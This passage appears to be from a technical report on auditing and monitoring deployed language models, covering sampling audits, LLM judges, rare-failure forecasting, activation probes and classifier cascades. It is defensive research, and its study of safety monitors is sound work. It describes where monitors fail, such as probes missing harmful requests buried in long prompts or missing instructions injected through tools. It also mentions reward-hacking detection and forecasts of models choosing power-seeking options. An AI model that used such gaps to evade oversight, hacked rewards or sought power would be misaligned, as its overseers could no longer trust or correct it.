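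Pooling hides failures that have local causes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the overall accuracy of a set of outputs as the average of the accuracies of its groups, weighted by their size. This average can be the same whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few groups. Among 3,000 shops that send equal numbers of replies, the pooled failure rate is 0.1 percent if every shop gets one reply in 1,000 wrong. It is also 0.1 percent if three shops have pasted in the wrong returns policy and get every reply wrong, while the rest make no mistakes.

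A second look can separate these two cases. The software firm would find about three bad replies either way, and could then read ten more from each shop that sent a bad one. All ten would be wrong if the shop had the wrong policy, but almost certainly right if it had an ordinary error rate. These 30 extra reviews would cost about $12.50.

Milder local failures are harder to find. If one shop's instructions cause 5 percent of its replies to go wrong, 50 of its customers a month get a wrong answer, but checking a single reply from that shop has only a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem. Errors that affect one group of customers are also easy to miss. If 100 of the 3,000 sampled replies are in Spanish and all are correct, the true error rate in Spanish could still be as high as 3 percent.

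### Checking the riskiest outputs more often

An auditor who has some idea of where failures occur can find many more of them with the same number of checks. In the earlier glass-dish example, a million replies would include 10,000 about heat or safety, and ten of those would be dangerously wrong. A random sample of 3,000 replies has a 3 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the shop takes 1,500 replies from the 10,000 about heat or safety and 1,500 from the rest, the chance rises to 80 percent.

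The shop then has to correct for oversampling the safety group. On average it finds 1.5 dangerous replies in 3,000, and treating that as the overall rate would overestimate the danger by a factor of 50. So it weights each sampled reply by the number of replies it represents, which is 6.7 for the safety group (10,000 divided by 1,500) and 660 for the rest. The weighted count of dangerous replies is ten on average, which matches the true number.

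The image-sharing platform Pinterest checks a sample of posts to estimate how many of the posts people see break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected. Every post has some chance of selection, because the estimate would otherwise miss any kind of post that could never be sampled. With the same number of labels, the method found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone.

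Those results come from posts on a social platform, not AI output, and a language model labelled the posts. Having more violations in the sample doesn't increase precision proportionally, because the weights add noise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and the margin of error shrank by 46 percent, the same reduction as from about 3.4 times as many labels. Relying much more heavily on the risk score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the margin 2.9 times as wide.

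For the shop, a single dangerous reply from outside the safety group would count as 660 and badly distort the estimate. A poor risk score makes this more likely. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by up to 63 percent.

Weighting works less well when the risk score comes from another language model that is confident about the wrong things. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model's uncertainty to predict where a larger one would fail. Methods that weighted individual answers by this prediction did no better than random sampling. But sorting the answers into five groups by the smaller model's uncertainty, then sampling randomly within each group, achieved the same precision with 22.9 percent fewer labels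 on average.

Sampling from groups of answers can make an accuracy estimate worse if the checks are divided badly among the groups. Choi and colleagues grouped the exam answers of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. When they allocated checks in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 points expected from plain random sampling. When they gave every group the same number of checks, the error was 4.56 points. A shop that split its checks equally among ten categories of question, most of them tiny, could therefore do worse than one that picked replies at random.

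Providers can also estimate failure rates by altering the model itself, which a shop that rents its model cannot do. Counting failures directly is slow when they are rare. In one test in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 100,000 outputs from a model contained eight failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead push the model's internal state towards unsafe answers, so that failures become common. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. The method could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting.

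### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can grade every output, but its mistakes distort the count. A judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. The outputs it flags are therefore a mixture of real failures and false positives. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, writing about medical screening in 1978, showed how to recover the true rate:

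true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and flags 6.5 percent of the shop's replies. The formula gives 0.015 / 0.75, so 2 percent of the replies are faulty. Among 1,000 replies, the judge catches 16 of the 20 faulty ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its 65 flags are correct. A shop that used the flagged rate as its error rate would overestimate its errors by a factor of more than three.

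The correction is accurate only if the specificity estimate is accurate. If the true specificity is 94 percent, the same 6.5 percent flag rate implies an error rate of 0.7 percent, and if it is 96 percent, the error rate is 3.3 percent. The specificity estimate matters more when failures are rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable posts produces about as many false detections as real ones.

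Someone therefore has to measure the judge's error rates against human labels, and this can take more labels than reading the outputs directly. Choi and colleagues derive a formula for comparing the two. By this formula, the shop in the example would need about 4.5 times as many human labels to reach a given precision with its judge as it would by having its agent read a random sample without the judge.

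Their experiments suggest this is the usual outcome. Eight models graded each other's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, making 56 pairs. Using the judge saved human labels in only six pairs, and in none on a second exam with images. One judge graded 84 percent of answers correctly but would still have required four times as many human labels as direct reading, because a judge can score well by accepting most answers from a model that is usually correct.

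Running the judge also costs money, so at October 2026 prices the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. At $0.42 a label, two of the 56 pairs would have saved money. Cheaper tokens would lower these thresholds but not the number of human labels needed to measure the judge. Exam questions are also unlike customer emails. Choi and colleagues assumed that auditors could find enough wrong answers to test the judge on, which is expensive when errors are rare.

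### Prediction-powered inference

The same judge becomes more useful if the shop combines its grades with human labels in a different way. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the judge, and ignores what they show directly about the error rate. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) writes the estimate as

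human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the human-checked outputs)

where λ is a weight that reflects how far to trust the judge.

Suppose the shop's agent reads 1,000 random replies and finds that 24, or 2.4 percent, are faulty. The judge flagged 7.5 percent of those 1,000 replies but only 6.5 percent of all replies. The agent's sample was apparently a little worse than average, so 2.4 percent is probably too high. With a λ of 0.24, the estimate falls to about 2.2 percent.

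For a judge with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, a λ of 0.24 is close to the best value, and the shop then needs about 18 percent fewer human labels than it would without the judge. With λ set to 1, which makes a flag equivalent to a human verdict, it would need 2.6 times as many as without the judge. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average with either value of λ, because the judge's errors affect both of the rates in the brackets and cancel out.

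An 18 percent saving is modest, but it grows if the judge is better or if the agent can concentrate on the replies the judge is most likely to get wrong. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that concentrates on those replies and also chooses, for each item, whether to use a small judge, a large one or both. One test used AI-written summaries of hospital patients' laboratory results. Simple clues such as the length of a note help predict where the judges will fail. The method can produce narrower margins of error than a single judge, though the gains varied with the judges' prices and the budget. The researchers inserted the test's errors into the hospital records themselves, so the test may not reflect the mistakes a model makes on its own.

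### Audits that can stop early

Auditors like to look at results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough, but this makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. A 95 percent interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time if the auditor computes it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who recomputes it after every review has more chances to get a wrong interval, and may stop when that happens.

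*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) provides intervals for the error rate that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. In this method, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the error rate. Bets against the true value are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 on them. The auditor can therefore, at any time, rule out any value against which the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20.

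The method also selects which outputs people review. As each output arrives, the method uses grades from several LLM judges and all earlier human labels to predict how uncertain the human verdict is. It is more likely to send an output for review when that uncertainty is higher. Every output has some chance of review, and weighting corrects for the unequal chances, much as at Pinterest.

In one test, Gao and colleagues estimated how often a language model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. They needed about 870 human labels to narrow the rate to a range of 10 percentage points, while the best rival method that allowed early stopping needed about 1,100. Across their tests, their method saved roughly 10 to 25 percent of the labels. Being able to stop at any time still requires more labels than fixing the sample size in advance. An auditor who did that and analyzed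 the results only once could reach the same range with about 360 random labels and no AI judge.

The guarantee doesn't depend on good judges. It held in simulations where the judges' errors were highly correlated and where all of them failed together on 8 percent of the items. Having people label the items the judges disagreed on took markedly more labels than choosing items at random, because judges can disagree about easy items and all give the same wrong answer to hard ones.

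It is not yet clear how useful the method is for rare failures, because the rates in the three tests on real data were between 52 and 62 percent, far from one in 1,000. Gao and colleagues also assume that the mix of outputs stays the same and that human labels are correct. A shop whose provider updates the model halfway through an audit would be averaging two different error rates.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

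Some failures are so rare that no sample of practical size would contain one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how often such failures occur from near misses, in which a model answers a question safely but had some chance, perhaps one in 10,000, of answering it dangerously. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability, and measure it by asking the question many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

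The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *q* of every question in a test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which rises as *q* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. The theory of extreme values suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

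Suppose that among 1,000 test questions, the riskiest has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer and the tenth riskiest has a one in a million chance. A line through those two points predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 questions will produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, and this prediction can be made even if no dangerous answer appeared in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on questions designed to get Anthropic's models to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, so they tended to err on the side of caution.

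In another experiment, closer to the long tail, they generated 100,000 system prompts (a deployer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the model would be to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question under the worst of these prompts. The average error in the forecast probabilities was 0.05, or 0.14 where no prompt in the test set had made the harmful option the more likely choice. A provider could use such a test to estimate how badly its model might behave under the worst of its many customers' prompts.

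A tenfold margin of error is wide for deciding whether review is worthwhile, but it is much better than knowing nothing. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. They also tested no forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in volume, and they based each forecast on only ten questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that software had marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a small test set may contain none of the rare kinds of input that cause the worst failures, and a line fitted to the ordinary inputs then gives no information about the rare ones. They propose training the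 model so that its failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the error considerably in their experiments, but only a firm that can retrain the model can use the method.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the risk from the phrasings customers will use. They got better forecasts for unseen questions by combining estimates across a whole test set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to measure individual probabilities, which could make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more accurate.

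Low prices make this kind of test affordable for some cheap uses. For about $20, the shop could run 1,000 typical questions about returns through Luna 100 times each and use ordinary software to compare the return period in each answer with the correct one. Testing summaries or product advice this way would require a judge, whose false positives would far outnumber failures this rare.

### What a sample cannot stop

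Dobi and colleagues describe their system as "measurement, not enforcement". A label on a sampled post feeds into the estimate but triggers no action against that post. Sampling AI output has the same limit. If an assistant answers 3 million queries a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it gives 3,000 wrong answers a month. A sample of 2,995 answers contains about three wrong ones, and the other 2,997 or so reach their recipients unchecked.

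Even those three are usually found only after the recipients have read them. Only checking every reply before it is sent can protect the customer from dangerous advice about a glass dish.

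## Experiments on activation probes and classifier cascades

Checking every reply before it goes out makes sense only if the check costs much less than the reply. Activation probes come closest to meeting that condition because they reuse computation the model has already done. Most experiments on them come from companies that want to stop people from using AI for weapons or hacking, so the evidence is much stronger for detecting dangerous requests than for detecting routine errors, such as a reply that gives the wrong return period.

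### What a probe computes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are weights, *b* is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe flags the text if the score passes a threshold. To find the weights, developers run the model on texts already labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the weights until the scores fit the labels.

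In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how much computation it takes to monitor Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all 46 layers, with 4,096 activations in each, needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, so even one as small as Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The 27B model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the model's computation.

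Running a probe while serving users can slow a model more than the probe's arithmetic alone suggests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown with a probe they built at the AI company Reflection AI for its Beam model. They ran Beam on four chips with 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8 percent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip cut the loss in output to 0.6 percent, but output per chip fell by about a fifth, so sharing a chip used the hardware more efficiently.

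Adding more probes takes little extra compute. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small classifiers at once while keeping 97 to 98 percent of normal output. Each classifier applies a short logical rule to a few features of the model's internal state. Their average accuracy across 24 tasks was about 80 percent, so although a provider could run hundreds of them on every reply, it could not act on everything they flagged.

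Much of the work happens before the probe goes into use. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on about a million passages, each labelled by a language model that answered a series of policy questions. In their tests, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text and gave a verdict in a single call, caught 72.7 percent. Both had thresholds that flagged at most about 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe can beat a much larger model because it learned from a slower and more careful labelling process, but it also inherits any mistakes in the labels.

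### A cascade with two thresholds

Probes make more mistakes than the best language models in many tests, so providers often pair the two. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a cascade that Google DeepMind tested for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. It handles each request as follows:

1. The probe scores the request while Gemini, Google's model, processes it.
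2. If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the request goes through.
3. If the score is at or above an upper threshold, the system flags the request at once.
4. If the score falls between the two, a separate language model reads the request and decides.

The probe costs almost nothing, so the cascade's average cost per request is roughly the share of requests in the middle band multiplied by the price of the second check. If 2 percent of requests fall in the band, the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as having the language model check every request. Moving the thresholds further apart raises the cost by sending more requests to the second check.

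Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second check made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A cascade can outperform its second stage because the probe and the language model make different mistakes, and some of the probe's most confident classifications are right where Flash would be wrong. However, the margins of error overlap for most of the settings they tried, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as good as Flash.

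Long inputs caused trouble for some probes. The test included prompts of up to a million tokens in which the harmful request was a tiny part of the text:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses only its highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses its highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

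Averaging the probe's scores over a whole prompt hides a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score avoids that, but it gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to set off a false alarm. The ten-token average is a good compromise, and the researchers chose it for further tests. The choice matters little for customer replies and colour tags, which are short, but it might matter more for a summary of a long email thread.

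A cascade can be built into a single probe, which would suit a deployer that runs one model and doesn't want to pay for another. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that first computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and stops there if the score is clearly high or low. Otherwise, it adds terms that multiply activations together, which can pick up combinations that the sum misses. This performed about as well as computing all the terms every time, while using only slightly more of the probe's parameters on average than the sum alone.

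### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published the running costs of several successive systems for blocking help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's replies. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

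Cunningham and colleagues then tested three later designs against a version of that pair. The first replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request that led to it. It was harder to fool but used about 50 percent more compute. The second was a cascade in which a small classifier read everything and passed about 10 percent of traffic to a larger one, using 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The third, published in January 2026, used a probe for the first stage and needed over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

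| System | Cost relative to the pair of classifiers | Implied overhead | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | about 36% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | about 7% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | about 0.8% | 0.050% |

The implied overheads are estimates, made by multiplying each system's relative compute use by the 23.7 percent overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage overhead to a model that uses more compute. The classifier pair that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison also refused much less traffic than the pair Sharma and colleagues described, so the two pairs were not identical. An overhead of around 1 percent for the final system is plausible, but nobody has published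 a direct measurement.

The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold drop in cost. A newer classifier and more efficient software had already cut the cost by a factor of three, so the cascade itself cut it by a factor of about 1.8. The cascade's small first classifier still read everything and accounted for about 77 percent of the total cost. Replacing that classifier with a probe removed most of the remaining cost. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

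The cheaper final system showed no sign of being easier to defeat than the pair. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in it, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the pair, though one weakness is too few for a precise rate.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with safety reasoning taking up as much as 16 percent of total compute in some of the company's launches. If the total includes the safety reasoning, that adds about 19 percent to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI also screens with small classifiers first in some areas, such as biology and self-harm, but it often starts a new product with stricter policies and relatively heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Its figure therefore shows how much compute monitoring can take around a launch, while Anthropic's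 shows how little it can take once a provider has refined a system for one kind of harm.

### The work behind a flag rate of 0.05 percent

A provider that handles 10 million queries a day and flags 0.05 percent of them has 5,000 flags a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 42 hours, or the full working day of five or six people, and costs about $2,100 at $50 an hour. A flagged chemistry question probably needs more care than a refund email. If each review takes five minutes, the provider needs about 52 people a day, which costs nearly $21,000.

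Generating 10 million replies as long as the frying pan reply would cost about $2,000 on GPT-6 Luna. The flagging software adds perhaps 1 percent to the cost of the service and flags only one query in 2,000, but human review of those flags would more than double the cost, even at 30 seconds per review.

Anthropic's system avoids this expense by refusing flagged queries automatically, so people whose harmless questions are flagged get no answer. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many flagged queries were harmful, but harmful queries are probably so rare that most flags are false positives.

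Few other monitors have matched a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent. At the setting that caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At 10 million such sessions a day, that rate would produce 56,000 false alarms daily. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 0.09 percent, but the probe then missed more harmful passages.

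### Monitors that read only the text

A deployer that rents its model needs a monitor that works from the text alone. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for what such a monitor costs per conversation:

cost = *k*ᵢₙ × *R* + *k*ₒᵤₜ × *N* × *W*

Here *R* is the number of tokens the monitor reads across all its checks, *W* is the number it writes when it answers once per check, and *k*ᵢₙ and *k*ₒᵤₜ are the prices per token read and written. *N* is the number of answers it averages at each check. *R* depends on how often the monitor checks and how much of the conversation it rereads each time.

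Suppose a customer and a shop's assistant exchange 20 messages of 200 tokens each, and Luna checks each message with a 50-token answer. If Luna reads only the newest message each time, it reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in total, which costs $0.0009. If it rereads the whole conversation at every message and averages five answers each time, it reads 42,000 tokens and writes 5,000, which costs $0.0067, more than seven times as much. A single reply has no earlier conversation to reread, so text monitors are relatively cheaper for short exchanges than for long ones.

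Pramod and colleagues tested text monitors on about 6,200 artificial conversations with AI agents. They let each monitor flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations. Limits of this kind are common in research, but this one is far too high for 10 million queries a day, where it would permit a million false alarms. In one part of the test, the user spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. Most monitors running on the open model Gemma 4 flagged 78 to 96 percent of these conversations, but only 14 to 50 percent at a useful moment, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Most of the badly timed flags came before the first harmful step.

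A monitor that did well on one kind of harm could fail on another. In a second part of the test, the harmful instruction reached the agent through a document or tool instead of the user. A model told to judge the requests in the conversation ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The same model did so 98.5 percent of the time when told to judge the agent's actions. Both versions read the same text and cost about the same per check, so a deployer could choose the worse one without knowing it.

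Small text classifiers can be much cheaper than language models. Belenky, Itria and Johns (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, 2026) trained one on a laptop in 15 hours to detect reward hacking, in which an agent passes the literal test for a task but defeats the task's purpose. The classifier turns the record of the agent's work into a short list of numbers and applies a linear probe to them, so it doesn't need access to the agent's activations. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 83 percent of hacks, compared with 71 percent for an LLM judge.

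Belenky and colleagues estimate the cost at about a ten-thousandth of a cent per run, compared with about one cent for the judge. The estimate is rough and compares the cost of a laptop's electricity with the list price of a commercial model, but even after a large correction the judge would be far more expensive. At that price, a shop could check a Luna reply for about half a percent of what the reply cost to write.

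However, the classifier relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning. It caught only 9 percent of the hacks when the researchers removed that text, and a version trained without it caught 23 percent. A colour tag or a two-line summary often comes with no written reasoning.

Deployers can also download the models that OpenAI released in October 2025, which apply whatever written policy a deployer gives them, without having to collect labelled examples. OpenAI warns that these models are slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

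### Who can build a probe

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software for running probes on live traffic. The software can either stop a reply in progress or monitor it without slowing it down. Deployers have to run an open model on their own machines and supply their own trained probes. The software also depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and supports only one recent version of it. These requirements are manageable for a firm with an engineering team, but almost certainly not for the owner of a kitchenware shop.

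The shop may be able to get around the problem by feeding Luna's replies into an open model and probing that model's activations instead. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, replayed one model's answers through another and blocked those that the probe flagged. This cut the share of jailbreak attempts that got a harmful answer from 50 to about 4 percent.

Guan and colleagues estimate that a dedicated text monitor needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as a probe that reuses activations from the model that wrote the reply. Replaying the reply through a second model loses this saving, because the whole second model has to process the text. In their experiment, the second model had 32 billion parameters and the text monitor had 4 billion, so by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, replay would take about eight times as much computation as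 the text monitor.

A probe also needs checking after it is built. Guan and colleagues set one threshold to flag 5 percent of safe answers, but on new data it flagged 19 percent of them. A deployer that never read any outputs would not know whether its probe had drifted this way.

Most deployers will have to rely on the probes their provider chooses to run, and providers have little reason to train one for returns policies.

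### Ordinary mistakes

A probe detects the kinds of content that were in its training examples. Developers can collect thousands of malware requests as examples because most of them have something in common. Wrong prices and bad summaries may have little in common except being wrong, which depends on facts outside the text. If a shop's order record gives the wrong return period and the model copies it correctly, the model's activations may contain no sign of a problem.

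A model's activations hold some information about its own mistakes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests whether probes can detect mistakes in tool calls, the commands that a model sends to other software. Probes that caught 90 percent of the mistakes also flagged about 34 percent of correct calls on models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60 percent on models with about 8 billion. Incorrect values, such as a wrong order number, were typically harder to detect than errors in general.

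If ten calls in 1,000 are wrong, a probe on the larger models would flag nine of them along with about 337 correct ones. No firm would pay people to read all of those, but the probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade, with an LLM judge checking the 346 flagged calls instead of all 1,000. This would cut the judge's cost by about two-thirds but miss one error in ten. On the smaller models the saving would be half or less, and firms tend to choose small models for cheap work.

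Probes may be more useful for finding replies where a mistake would be serious than for finding the mistakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, their best probe caught 43 percent of these conversations, while the best language model caught 55 percent using up to a million times as much compute. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its performance, so a small firm would not need a large labelled dataset.

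In the earlier glass-dish example, a million replies included 10,000 about heat or safety, ten of which were dangerously wrong and caused $20,000 of harm each. Reading all one million replies would cost more than the harm it prevented. A probe as good as McKenzie and colleagues' would select 4,300 of the 10,000, plus 9,900 others by mistake. Reading those 14,200 would cost about $6,000 and, if the reviewer missed nothing, prevent an expected $86,000 of harm.

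The probe might do worse on real messages, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from their tests. A simpler option for the shop is a list of words such as "flame", "oven" and "shatter", which might find most of the same questions at no cost and works on a rented model. Neither method would select the reply about the frying pan, since nothing in it suggests danger.

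## Experiments on language models as judges of everyday output

Anyone who reads the frying pan reply beside the returns policy can see that they give different return periods. An LLM judge can make the same comparison for a fraction of a cent. Its value depends on how often it is right and how often it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

### Setting up a judge

Suppose the kitchenware shop also has a model summarise customers' messages for its agents. A customer writes that the handle of a new pan has come loose, asks for a replacement and mentions leaving on holiday on Friday. The summary reads, "Loose handle on new pan. Customer wants a refund and has sent photos." It gets the request wrong, leaves out the deadline and mentions photos that the customer didn't.

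The shop could set up a judge to catch such errors in four steps:

1. Write the criteria as separate yes-or-no questions. Does the message support every statement in the summary? Does the summary include any deadline the customer mentions? Does it record the right request?
2. Put the criteria, the customer's message and the summary into one prompt.
3. Ask for a verdict on each question in a fixed format that software can read, along with the sentence from the message that supports it.
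4. Have a person label a few hundred summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, then count how many faulty summaries the judge caught and how many sound ones it flagged.

The last step takes most of the work. If 1 percent of summaries are faulty, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, far too few for a test. The shop would have to collect known mistakes or plant some. Even if a judge catches 40 of 50 faulty summaries, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 90 percent.

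Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two counts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human grades on nine sets of texts. On one set, a rule that assigned grades without reading the answers matched the human grades 60 percent of the time, more often than any of the three LLM judges in the main test.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a GPT-5.4 judge that graded a student policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. The judge received three worked examples and the passages the chatbot had used. Its average grade for whether answers stuck to those passages was 1.67, compared with 1.63 from people. But its agreement with people on individual answers was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on correctness was 0.14, and the judge graded more generously than people did. A judge can therefore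 come close to people's average grade and still be a poor guide to which answers are bad.

### Accuracy on unsupported claims, omissions and wrong values

A judge needs to see the text that should support a claim to catch an unsupported one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed) was 57 to 59 percent, where chance is 50 percent. With the document, it was 77.5 to 79.5 percent. A shop would therefore gain little from paying for a better judge if it left the customer's message out of the prompt.

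The judge may not need the whole source. In one test, giving it only the most relevant 11 percent preserved 98 percent of its ability to find errors. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Even a judge with a balanced accuracy of 78 percent mostly raises false alarms when errors are rare. If one summary in 100 were faulty, and the judge caught 78 percent of faulty summaries and passed 78 percent of sound ones, the shop would spend $12 on having an agent read about 29 flagged summaries for each error found. Customer messages are probably easier to judge than the claims in this test, but the shop would have to measure that.

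If a shop skips the agent and sends the judge's complaints straight back to the drafting model, the answers can get worse. Kumar and colleagues found this in a test of following instructions. The model's first answers met 84 percent of the requirements, but only 70 percent after it revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions. Telling the model to revise, without giving it advice, raised the figure from 84 to 87 percent.

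There is less evidence on omissions. The closest evidence is from a set of chemistry answers in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, where models judged whether a student had included a required point. The three LLM judges agreed with the teaching assistants' labels 76 to 79 percent of the time. Two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, agreed 80 to 81 percent of the time. One of them, Jev, made all 5,003 judgments across the study's nine sets for 6.3 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times as much. But looking for a listed point is easier than noticing that an unlisted one is missing, so the shop's criteria have to specify what a summary must contain.

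Judges are better at catching wrong values when they have the right ones to compare. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), Selvam and Ghosh altered a fact in a set of passages, for example changing a 48 percent rise in attendance to 35 percent, and had three models answer questions from the altered text. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. They flagged 85 percent of the answers that adopted the false value, but only 67 percent of those that gave both the true and the false one.

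### Preferences that distort the verdict

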